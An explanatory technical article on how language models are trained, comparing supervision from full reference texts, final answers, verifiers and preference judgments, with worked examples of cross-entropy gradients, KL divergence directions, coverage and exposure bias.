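# Training signals for language models: reproducing known text and generating for unseen inputs

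## What the trainer knows in each setting

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary, each a word or part of a word, a probability of coming next. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers from which it computes those probabilities, until its output improves by some measure. The measure they can use depends on what they have to compare the output with. Sometimes they have a complete text that the model should have predicted. Often they have only the final answer to an arithmetic problem, a set of tests for a computer program, or somebody's opinion that one reply is better than another.

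### Scoring a text and writing one

A language model uses the same probabilities to score existing text and to generate new text. To score a text, the model computes the probability of the actual next token at each position, then multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write this as π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × …, where x is the prompt, y is the answer and each token's probability depends on everything before it.

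To write a new text, the computer draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample. It includes any reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values shift them toward the tokens that were already likely.

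When the model scores a text, the preceding words are always the real ones, and it processes all positions at once. When it writes, an early mistake stays in the text it continues, and it must produce tokens one after another, so writing takes a lot of computing time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 8 computing nodes for training and 20 for writing samples, and the training nodes still spent 75% of their time waiting for text.

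A small example shows how far scoring and writing can come apart. For the prompt "17 × 6 =", suppose a model gives these probabilities, treating each number as a single token:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 102 (correct) | 0.25 |
| 112 | 0.50 |
| 92 | 0.25 |

The model gives the right answer, "102", a probability of 0.25, but when it writes at temperature 1 it produces 112 half the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.6, the value Ettinger and colleagues use for their evaluations, raises the probability of 112 to about 0.61 and lowers that of 102 to about 0.19. A system that always takes the most likely token would answer 112 every time. The model usually writes a wrong answer, but it gives the right one enough probability for a trainer to build on.

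### Four settings

A sample may be worded completely differently from any text the trainer has on file, so comparing it token by token with a reference makes little sense. The trainer can instead give the whole sample a number, called the reward. Reinforcement learning then changes the model so that samples with higher rewards become more probable, usually through policy gradient methods. In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing the next token, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

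What the trainer knows falls into four cases.

| Setting | What the trainer holds fixed | What the model chooses | Where the correction comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reference text | The prompt and every token of the answer | Nothing; it only gives probabilities to the tokens | The reference token at each position |
| Final answer only | The prompt and the correct final answer | The reasoning trace and the answer it ends in | A comparison of the two final answers |
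| Verifier, no reference answer | The prompt and a program that tests answers | The whole answer | The result of the test |
| Neither | The prompt | The whole answer | Judgments by people or models, or agreement among the model's own samples |

Online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new samples throughout training, is used in every setting except the one with a full reference text, so its use doesn't imply that ground truth is absent. The trainer often knows the correct answer and leaves open only how the model reaches it.

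The trainer treats a full reference text as correct, whether or not it is. Models now write much of this text. Ettinger and colleagues built a fine-tuning set of about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning traces largely from two existing models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Training on such a trace teaches the model to reproduce another model's working token by token, including any detours.

When the trainer knows only the final answer, a verifier compares the model's answer with it. A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is correct, and training against one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Papers define the term differently. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) defines RLVR as comparing each output with a reference solution. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also includes any deterministic checker, such as a suite of tests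 for code, so a reader can't tell from the term alone whether an answer key existed.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses several checkers, and all but one need a reference answer. One requires an exact string match, and another tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. For questions with freer wording, a small language model reads the question, the true answer and the predicted answer, and replies yes or no. The checker that needs no reference answer runs a program against test cases.

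Even there, a solution has often existed at some point. For many of their coding problems, Ettinger and colleagues had a model write a solution and a set of tests, then ran the tests on the solution. They kept the problems whose solutions passed more than 80% of the tests and discarded the tests that failed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes each training task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and the pipeline that builds the tasks also produces reference solutions. A task's setting depends on what the reward uses, regardless of what else the developer has stored. Other tasks never had a single right answer. If a prompt asks for a reply under 100 words with no commas, a program can check both constraints, and many different replies will pass.

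Where neither an answer nor a verifier exists, someone or something has to judge the output. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the example of two true explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, one about a lunar descent and the collection of samples and the other about a special rocket. People can say which they prefer far more easily than they can write a rule for choosing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is and supplies the reward from then on.

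A reward model only approximates what people want, and developers avoid using one when they can. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose RLVR for the Mellum 2 models because a program could unambiguously check the responses to every prompt in the training set. They therefore didn't need a reward model, whose noise might have overwhelmed the signal. The trainer can also compute a reward without any outside judge by using the model's own output, for instance how certain it is. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) reviews work of this kind.

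One training run can combine these settings. The reinforcement learning set for the Olmo 3 reasoning models contains 104,869 prompts. About 80% are mathematics, code or instruction-following prompts whose replies a program can check, so most of the set has ground truth. The rest are chat prompts whose replies a language model scores between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer and sometimes without one.

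In the multiplication example, a trainer with the full reference text has "102", or a worked solution that ends in it, and raises the probability of exactly those tokens. A trainer with only the final answer checks whether the model's output ends in 102, regardless of whether the model first writes "10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42" or something else. A verifier without a stored answer could divide the model's answer by 6 and check that the result is 17. A trainer with no reference text, final answer or verifier might ask a person, or fall back on the model's most frequent answer, which is 112.

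### Whose text the model learns from

Settings also differ in the source of the text used for an update. Training is on-policy when the text is sampled from the current model, and off-policy when it comes from anywhere else, such as human authors, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues distinguish these terms from offline and online, which describe whether the dataset stays fixed or grows through new interaction during training.

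Training can give detailed feedback whether the text comes from another source (off-policy) or from the model itself (on-policy). Of the two most common methods, supervised fine-tuning is off-policy and trains the model to predict chosen reference answers, which gives it a target at every token. Reinforcement learning is on-policy and typically gives one number for a whole sample. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes an on-policy method with more detailed feedback, in which the student model writes the sample and a teacher model grades each token. DeepSeek now uses this method as the last stage of its training.

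Large runs are rarely strictly on-policy. Long samples take much longer to finish than short ones, so DeepSeek pauses unfinished samples while training continues, then resumes them with the updated model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that some samples therefore contain tokens from earlier versions of the model, and a few consist entirely of such tokens. To keep the training text close to what the current model would produce, the developers cap the share of older text and exclude the most outdated tokens from the loss.

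### The two directions of KL divergence

Comparing two models, or a model and its data, requires some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

The calculation takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each possible outcome i, then averages these logarithms using P as the weights. Because the weights come from P, swapping P and Q changes the result.

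Suppose a word appears in a collection of texts as "colour" half the time and "color" the other half, so P = (0.5, 0.5). A model assigns the two spellings probabilities Q = (0.9, 0.1).

- Forward, from data to model: KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.
- Reverse, from model to data: KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The gap widens as the model assigns less probability to the second spelling. At Q = (0.99, 0.01), the forward divergence is about 1.61 and the reverse about 0.64. If the probability of "color" falls to zero, the forward divergence becomes infinite, while the reverse reaches only ln 2, or about 0.69. *TMPO* (2026) derives the general rule from the same sums. In the forward direction, the penalty for ruling out something that occurs in the data has no limit, while the reverse direction allows the model to settle on one option. Researchers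 call these behaviours mode-covering and mode-seeking, respectively.

The two directions correspond to the two ways of training. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence from the data to the model. The log-likelihood loss differs from that divergence only by the randomness of the data, which training cannot change. Reinforcement learning often penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before this stage. In Lambert's notation, the goal is to maximise the expected reward minus β × KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The 2026 paper shows that this is equivalent to minimising a reverse divergence, from the policy to a version of the reference model reweighted towards high-reward answers.

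Reinforcement learning corresponds to minimizing reverse KL only when it includes the KL penalty, which is common but not universal. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty, as several other developers have, and reported no instability as a result.

The choice of KL direction can matter a good deal. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to match a teacher on news facts it had not known. The model reached 38% accuracy with forward KL and 11% with reverse, probably because reverse KL weights each outcome by the student's own probability, so a fact the student hasn't learned contributes little to the average. The gap was smaller on a tool-use task where the model already had some ability, with 66% for forward KL and 56% for reverse.

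*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where reverse KL did better, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than was useful. The two findings are compatible because the other distribution was a teacher with new information in the news experiment, but a reference model serving as an anchor in the mathematics experiment. Trying to cover everything the reference model might have written is a poor way to improve on it.

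### From pre-training to use

A present-day model goes through most of these settings in order. In pre-training, it starts with random parameters and learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. Every document supplies its own targets, so this is the full-reference setting at its largest scale. Ettinger and colleagues used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main phase, followed by more selective phases of 50 to 100 billion tokens each. DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens for V4.1-Flash.

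Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, one of Meta's Llama base models continued "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida. Supervised fine-tuning comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives nearly the same formula for the pretraining and fine-tuning objectives, except that fine-tuning takes the prompt as given and counts only the tokens of the answer.

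Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. It does not require online sampling or a judge. For their reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues paired a strong model's answer to each of 200,000 prompts with one from a much weaker model, assuming that the strong model's answer would generally be better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that developers who want reasoning or agent skills with checkable outcomes often skip preference tuning.

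Reinforcement learning usually follows and depends on the earlier training because it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", in the words of *What Broke & Why*. The model in the multiplication example writes the correct answer, 102, a quarter of the time, so it will soon produce an answer the trainer can reward. If the probability were one in a billion, it would be better for the trainer to show the model the answer.

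This stage has been growing. The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to train, 47 of them for pre-training and its follow-up phases. The team later extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. Lambert, who worked on it, estimates that the full run took about 28 days on 224 processors, with scores still rising when it stopped. Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 confirms that pre-training comes before post-training and mentions paid workers who select preferred answers, but it gives no token counts or rewards.

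Once the model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed, and it responds to prompts for which the user often has no answer. Nobody scores most of these replies, but some contribute to later training. For example, DeepSeek collects failures that its employees report, recreates the circumstances as simulated tasks, and adds a verification system to test later samples.

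## Training on text that already exists

With a full reference text, the trainer can correct the model at every position. The procedure is the same for a web page in pre-training and a worked solution in fine-tuning.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is "17 × 6 =" and the reference answer is "102". The model uses the prompt to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. If the logits are 0 for 102, 0.693 for 112 and 0 for 92, their exponentials are 1, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, as in the earlier table.

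The trainer then computes the log-likelihood loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token. Here it is −ln 0.25, or about 1.386. A model that gave 102 a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of 102 approaches zero. Most papers call this cross-entropy loss, because it compares the model's probabilities with a "one-hot" target that has 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* points out that the zeros remove every term in the cross-entropy sum except the one for the true token.

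To reduce the loss, the trainer needs to know how it changes with each logit. In terms of the logits z, the loss is

L = −z(true) + ln Σ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The derivative of the second term with respect to the logit of token k is exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), which is simply the probability p(k). The first term contributes −1 for the true token and nothing for the others. The gradient is therefore p − 1 for the true token and p for every other token. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction:

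| Answer | Probability | Gradient | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 (reference) | 0.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| 112 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 92 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

If the trainer could add these pushes directly to the logits, the probability of 102 would rise from 0.25 to about 0.52 and the loss would fall to 0.66. In practice, the logits depend on billions of parameters, so an algorithm called backpropagation works out how each parameter affected the loss, and the trainer changes them all slightly. The push on 102 weakens as its probability rises, falling to only 0.01 when the probability reaches 0.99.

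The loss has no separate term for wrong answers. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that the other tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one. The paper also rewrites the gradient as a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model draws a token and receives a reward of 1/p if it is the true one, where p is that token's probability, and zero otherwise. For 102, which has a probability of 0.25, the reward would be 4. Training doesn't require drawing a token, because the reference text already shows which one would receive the reward.

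### All positions at once

The trainer averages the loss over all the tokens in a reference text. In the textbook's example, "So long and thanks for all", the model first predicts what follows "So", then what follows "So long", and so on. With this method, called teacher forcing, the second prediction starts from the true words "So long" even if the model gave "long" almost no probability.

Teacher forcing lets the computer train on every position at the same time. The prediction at position 500 doesn't depend on what the model predicted at position 499, because the true text is available from the start. Older recurrent networks still had to read a text one item after another. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, can process a whole sequence in parallel, as MIT's *Transformers* explains. They need a causal mask, which prevents each position from using any later token.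 Without the mask, the task would be trivial because the model could copy the next token from its input, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington.

One pass over a 1,000-token document produces about 1,000 predictions, each with its own correction, whereas generating 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes. If training also needed one pass per token, pre-training on trillions of tokens would be far too slow.

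### Why the model ends up matching the data

The same words can be followed by different text in different places. Suppose "17 × 6 =" occurs ten times in the training text, followed nine times by 102 and once by 112. Averaged over the ten occurrences, the gradient for each token is p − q, where p is the model's probability for that token and q is the share of cases in which it came next. The gradient is zero only when p equals q for every token. A perfectly trained model would therefore give 112 a probability of 0.1, and at temperature 1 it would write the wrong answer one time in ten.

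*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses these shares to describe the target of pre-training. The average loss is the forward KL divergence plus the data's entropy, or randomness. On the ten occurrences, the loss starts at about 1.32, of which 0.33 is entropy and 0.99 is divergence that training can remove.

Most long passages occur just once in the training text, so the observed share of next tokens after each one is 1 for a single token and 0 for all others. Matching these shares exactly would mean memorising the corpus. A model trained on trillions of tokens mostly can't do that, so it has to apply what it learned from one passage to others that resemble it. This is how it can assign sensible probabilities to text it has never seen.

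### Hiding other parts of the text

Besides predicting the next token, a model can learn from a known text by filling in missing parts. BERT, an earlier kind of language model, learned by masked reconstruction. The trainer replaced some words with a mask symbol, and the model predicted them from the words on both sides. The loss is the same as in next-token prediction but applies only at the masked positions. Google's T5 models used span reconstruction, in which the trainer removed runs of several tokens and the model wrote out the missing runs in order.

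BERT is good at filling a few gaps but has no natural way to write a text from scratch. Masked diffusion models fix this by varying the amount of masking. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues describe the procedure in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026). For each text, the trainer draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability t, computes the usual loss on the masked tokens, and divides it by t. In a 100-token text, a rate of 0.1 masks about ten tokens and multiplies the loss on each by ten, while a rate of 0.5 masks about fifty and doubles the loss on each.

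Since the masking rate can be anything up to 1, the model also trains on texts that are almost entirely masked. To generate text, it starts from a row of masks, fills them all in, keeps a few of the predictions and repeats. The weighted loss gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of a text rather than its exact value. *DIFFA-2* (2026), which describes a model for understanding audio, notes this bound for the LLaDA family of diffusion models.

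The model can write several tokens in one pass, which makes generation fast, but tokens chosen at the same time may not fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", which mixes "she sells" with "they sell". Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma Diffusion replaces tokens with random ones during training instead of masking them, so it also learns to revise tokens already in place.

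Diffusion has taken more computation to train than next-token prediction. Kuleshov and colleagues cite estimates of 16 times as much for the same prediction quality, though later work has narrowed the gap. Developers can also combine the two losses. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on both, which drafts several tokens by diffusion and checks them with its own next-token predictions. It produces about six times as many tokens per pass as a comparably accurate left-to-right model.

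Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps the left-to-right loss but counts only the answer. *Aegis* (2025), a paper on tracing errors in systems of several AI agents, writes this as

L = −Σ M(t) × log p(y(t) | x, y(<t))

where M(t) is 1 for a token of the response and 0 for a token of the prompt. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?", the model reads the question and uses it, but the trainer doesn't correct the model's predictions of the question itself. Developers want it to answer such questions, and have little use for a model that writes them.

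Even when the next token is known, a trainer can use a signal other than this loss. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) took solutions to competition mathematics problems and had a 14-billion-parameter model reason before predicting each selected token. The model made eight attempts at each position and received a reward of 1 for each prediction that matched the text. Its accuracy on the hardest tokens rose from 20.4% to 23.8%.

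The new method raised the original model's score on a test of 200 reasoning problems from 51.2% to 56.3%, while ordinary next-token training on the same solutions lowered it to 10.7%. The original model had already learned to write long reasoning traces, and imitating published solutions probably overwrote that habit. The result suggests that fine-tuning a reasoning model on a different kind of text can harm its performance, but it is weak evidence about next-token prediction as a first stage of training.

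### What a single reference leaves out

The gradient pushes down a correct answer that differs from the training text just as it pushes down a wrong one. If the third answer in the table had been "one hundred and two" instead of 92, the push on it would still be −0.25. The wrong answer 112 gets a stronger push only because the model gave it a higher probability.

*Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) proves the general case for whole answers. With a single reference, each training step lowers the score of every valid alternative in proportion to its current probability. The proof treats the scores as separate numbers, but in a real model they depend on shared parameters. Raising the score of one correct answer may therefore also raise the scores of its close paraphrases. Having several references for a prompt helps too, because the model's probabilities then move towards the references'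 frequencies. Pre-training text has this variety for common phrases, but a fine-tuning set often has just one answer per prompt.

A harmless difference in wording can therefore add as much to the loss as an error. Suppose the reference reads "the answer is 102". If the model gives "answer" a probability of 0.25 and "result" a higher one, the loss at that word is 1.386. The loss at "102" is the same if the model gives it a probability of 0.25 and "112" a higher one.

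Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, treat many of the proposed remedies as changes to the target. They replace the one-hot target with

Q = γ × (one-hot target) + (1 − γ) × (another distribution)

where γ is the degree of trust in the reference token. The gradient is then p − Q. Label smoothing, for instance, spreads the remaining 1 − γ evenly over the vocabulary.

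Another family of methods multiplies the loss at each token by the probability the model already gives it. In the example, this reduces the push on 102 from 0.75 to about 0.19. That is sensible if the reference is noisy. But if the model doesn't know the answer, it slows learning where the reference would be most useful, and Xie and colleagues point out that the weighting is the same in both cases. Their method uses a teacher model to fill the rest of the target. If the teacher gives 102 a probability of 0.9 and supplies all of the remainder, the target for 102 becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925, and the push on it rises to about 0.68. The method did better than the alternatives in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset that they tried, but it needs a reliable teacher.

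The standard loss also gives every token the same weight. In "10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, so the answer is 102", the word "the" counts as much as "42". In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that common, easy tokens account for most of the gradient before the model has learned the rare ones that determine whether the reasoning is right. They make this claim about the average easy token, which is hard to reconcile with the gradient formula, since a token the model already gives a probability of 0.99 contributes almost no gradient. The argument works better for totals, because ordinary text has many easy tokens, and 75 tokens at 0.99 contribute as much as one at 0.25.

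Many of the methods that Shen and colleagues survey therefore skip or give less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. Weighting by the model's own probability does nearly the opposite, giving less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Such a token may be the most useful one in the text or a mistake, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. The right weighting probably depends on how good the references are.

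Long training on a single reference answer for each input can also make a model overconfident. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 12,000 mathematics problems, using the final answers without any reasoning. They tested it on 500 other problems and measured pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct.

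| Passes over the training data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% |

The model got better at answering on the first try but much worse at finding the answer in many tries. It became more confident in its most likely answers, most of which were wrong, so extra samples tended to repeat the same mistakes. The paper illustrates the trade-off with two problems. A model that always gives the right answer to one problem and the same wrong answer to the other scores 50% however many tries it gets. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on both problems scores only 10% on the first try, but will almost certainly solve both within 50 tries.

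### Why imitation still yields a usable generator

Despite these limits, imitation produces models good enough for later training to build on. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Later stages need good answers to be likely enough that some will turn up among a reasonable number of samples, but they don't need the model to reproduce the data's probabilities accurately.

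Their measure is the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

Here π is the data distribution, π̂ is the model, and y is a complete answer drawn from the data. The profile is the share of these answers whose probability under π̂ is at most 1/N of their probability under π, so a lower value is better, despite the name.

In the multiplication example, 102 has a probability of 0.9 in the data and 0.25 under the model, a ratio of 3.6. The other answer in the data, 112, is more likely under the model than in the data. The profile is 0.9 at N = 2, because only 102 has a ratio above 2, and zero at N = 4, because neither answer has a ratio that high. The model's probabilities are far from the data's, but a handful of samples will compensate for the difference.

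The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this same ratio, and the coverage profile describes how often the ratio is very large. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that one limits the other. For any N of at least e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

A model with low divergence must therefore have good coverage, but the bound is often very loose. In the example, the divergence is 0.99, so at N = 100 the bound allows up to 27% of answers to be uncovered, although none are. For long texts, the bound can be useless. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and N would then have to be about 10⁴⁴ to guarantee that at most a tenth of answers are uncovered.

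The paper's main theorem shows that maximising the likelihood can produce good coverage even when the KL divergence is enormous, and the guarantee does not depend directly on the length of the text. Suppose a spelling occurs once in a thousand cases and never appears in the training sample. A model that gives it zero probability has infinite KL divergence but can still cover the other 99.9% of cases. The logarithm in the loss also helps. When the model makes a training answer N times less likely than it is in the data, its log-likelihood falls by log N. A model with many such gaps would fit the training data poorly, so maximum likelihood would not select it.

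The paper links coverage to later performance through best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Training requires only text, but this method also requires a verifier or some other source of rewards when the model is used. The paper proves that good coverage of a task's good answers is enough for the method to work. If the coverage profile Cov_M is at most one half for some M, then 2M × log(1/ε) samples bring the expected reward to within Cov_M + ε of the expected reward of those good answers. With M = 4 and ε = 0.01, that is 37 samples. The multiplication example needs fewer, since ten samples contain 102 about 94% of the time.

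Coverage is necessary only in a weaker sense. For any gap in coverage, there is some reward function under which best-of-N sampling falls short by at least half the gap. On a particular task, the shortfall may be smaller. If only the final answer counts, for example, a model can miss most of the reasoning traces in the data and still reach the right answer by other routes. The data must also contain good answers, because a model can't learn to cover them by imitating text in which they never occur.

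One experiment tested whether coverage and divergence can follow different trends in practice by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph had eight intermediate layers of four nodes. In six of the layers, only one node led onward. In the other two, one odd-numbered node and one even-numbered node did, so there were four valid paths. The reference was always one of these four. In 90% of the fine-tuning graphs, where there was a choice, the reference used the odd-numbered node in odd-numbered layers and the even-numbered node in even-numbered layers. In the other 10% it did the opposite. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the rule was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

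The KL divergence kept falling throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, as the model shifted probability towards the more common rule. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Consider a model that can't tell which rule applies and divides its probability between the two corresponding paths:

| Probability on common / rare rule | KL divergence | Cov_5 | Correct in 1 sample | Correct within 5 samples |
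|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 82% | 94% |

The second model imitates better and is the better choice for a single attempt, but it does worse over five attempts because it so rarely uses the less common rule. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found the same pattern with real mathematics problems. In the graph experiment, coverage and divergence predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large.

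The evidence for the theory is still narrow. The experiments used small models on artificial tasks, and the main theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. Developers normally can't measure either quantity, because nobody knows the true probability of a web page or a worked solution, but they can compare saved versions of a model on reference texts that were not used in training. The procedure compares each version with every other and counts how often the other gives a text at least N times the probability. It then picks the version whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this selected a better starting point for repeated sampling than choosing the version with the lowest KL divergence.

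## When the model continues its own text

When a model trained with teacher forcing writes an answer, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose it is working out 17 × 6 and has wrongly written "10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 48". Hardly any training text contains that line, so the model has had little training in how to continue from it, and the trainer has no reference for what should come next. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that such errors can accumulate quickly along a sequence. Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between training and writing, because training exposes the model only to true prefixes.

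*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the log-likelihood loss fits the same distribution the model samples from when it writes. A model that matched the data perfectly would have no exposure bias, so the loss does not cause the problem by itself. Real models are imperfect, and the severity of the problem depends on how fast small imperfections grow with the length of the text.

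### Constant accuracy per step

The simplest answer uses two assumptions, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model gets every step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and it never recovers from an error. Its chance of success after t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times, or p^t. To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set p^t = s and solve for t:

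t = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, this gives the 50% horizon.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | about 693 steps | 37% |
| 0.9999 | about 6,931 steps | 90% |

Yann LeCun used this calculation in 2023 to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed to fail on long outputs. Sinha and colleagues are more hopeful because, by the same formula, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer once accuracy is high. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore matter a great deal on a long task.

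Neither assumption holds in general. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that the formula is accurate only if errors are independent, but a transformer reads its own earlier output at every step. The paper also cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a sequence. Models sometimes correct their mistakes, and many tokens in ordinary prose have acceptable alternatives, so an unexpected word need not be an error. These effects make p^t too low. Accuracy also sometimes falls as the text gets longer, which makes p^t too high.

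### What theory predicts about length

The same problem arose earlier in robotics. In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert from recorded examples, and a self-driving car that drifts slightly off the road may encounter views that the expert never recorded. Teacher forcing is imitation learning in which the expert is the source of the training text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) puts the learner's total error over T steps between Tε and T²ε, where ε is its average error per step along the expert's path. The total is Tε if errors don't accumulate, and it can approach T²ε if a single error spoils every step after it. With an ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, the range is 0.1 to 10.

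Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the log-likelihood loss can avoid the bad end of this range. Let π* be the source of the data, π̂ the trained model, n the number of complete training texts, and |Π| the number of different models that training could choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(π̂, π*) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum, over all possible texts, of the squared difference between the square roots of each text's two probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no text in common. With a million candidate models, 10,000 training texts and a δ of 0.05, the bound is about 0.0034, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 10,000. On any quality scale from 0 to 1, the model's average score can then fall below the data's average by at most the square root of this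 bound, about 0.06.

When the expert always gives the same answer to a given prompt, the model's text matches the expert's until the model first departs from that answer. Up to that point, the model is continuing the expert's text, as it did in training. The chance that it departs at some point is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's text or the model's own. A departure can lose at most the whole reward for the answer, however bad the rest of the text is. The log-likelihood loss keeps this chance low because its sum over the tokens is the negative log-probability of the expert's complete answer.

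Like the coverage theorem of Chen, Huang and colleagues, the result assumes that one of the candidate models reproduces the data source exactly. The total reward for an answer must also have a fixed upper limit, because if every step can earn a point, a longer answer has more points to lose. The model should also use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do, because with separate parameters for each position, ln|Π| would grow with length.

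Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the length of the task in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but it did when a transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex expert.

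Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask what happens when no candidate model reproduces the source exactly. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(π̂, π*) ≤ C × (the smallest D² of any candidate) + (an error that vanishes with more data)

Ideally, C would be a small constant, but for the log-likelihood loss C can grow in proportion to H, the number of tokens in the text, even if no candidate assigns extremely low probabilities.

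Choosing between models by their loss can select the wrong one. Suppose each text has 1,000 tokens and there are two candidate models. Model A matches the data exactly except on one prompt in 1,000, where it gives every true token half the probability it should. Model B is very slightly wrong everywhere, with a KL divergence of 0.0005 per token.

| Model | Average extra loss per text | Squared Hellinger distance |
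|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | at most 0.002 |
| B | 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.50 | about 0.24 |

The loss prefers B, although A writes perfect text for 999 prompts in 1,000. It charges A for all 1,000 tokens of a text that was already a failure after the first few. (The distance for B assumes that its errors at different tokens are independent.)

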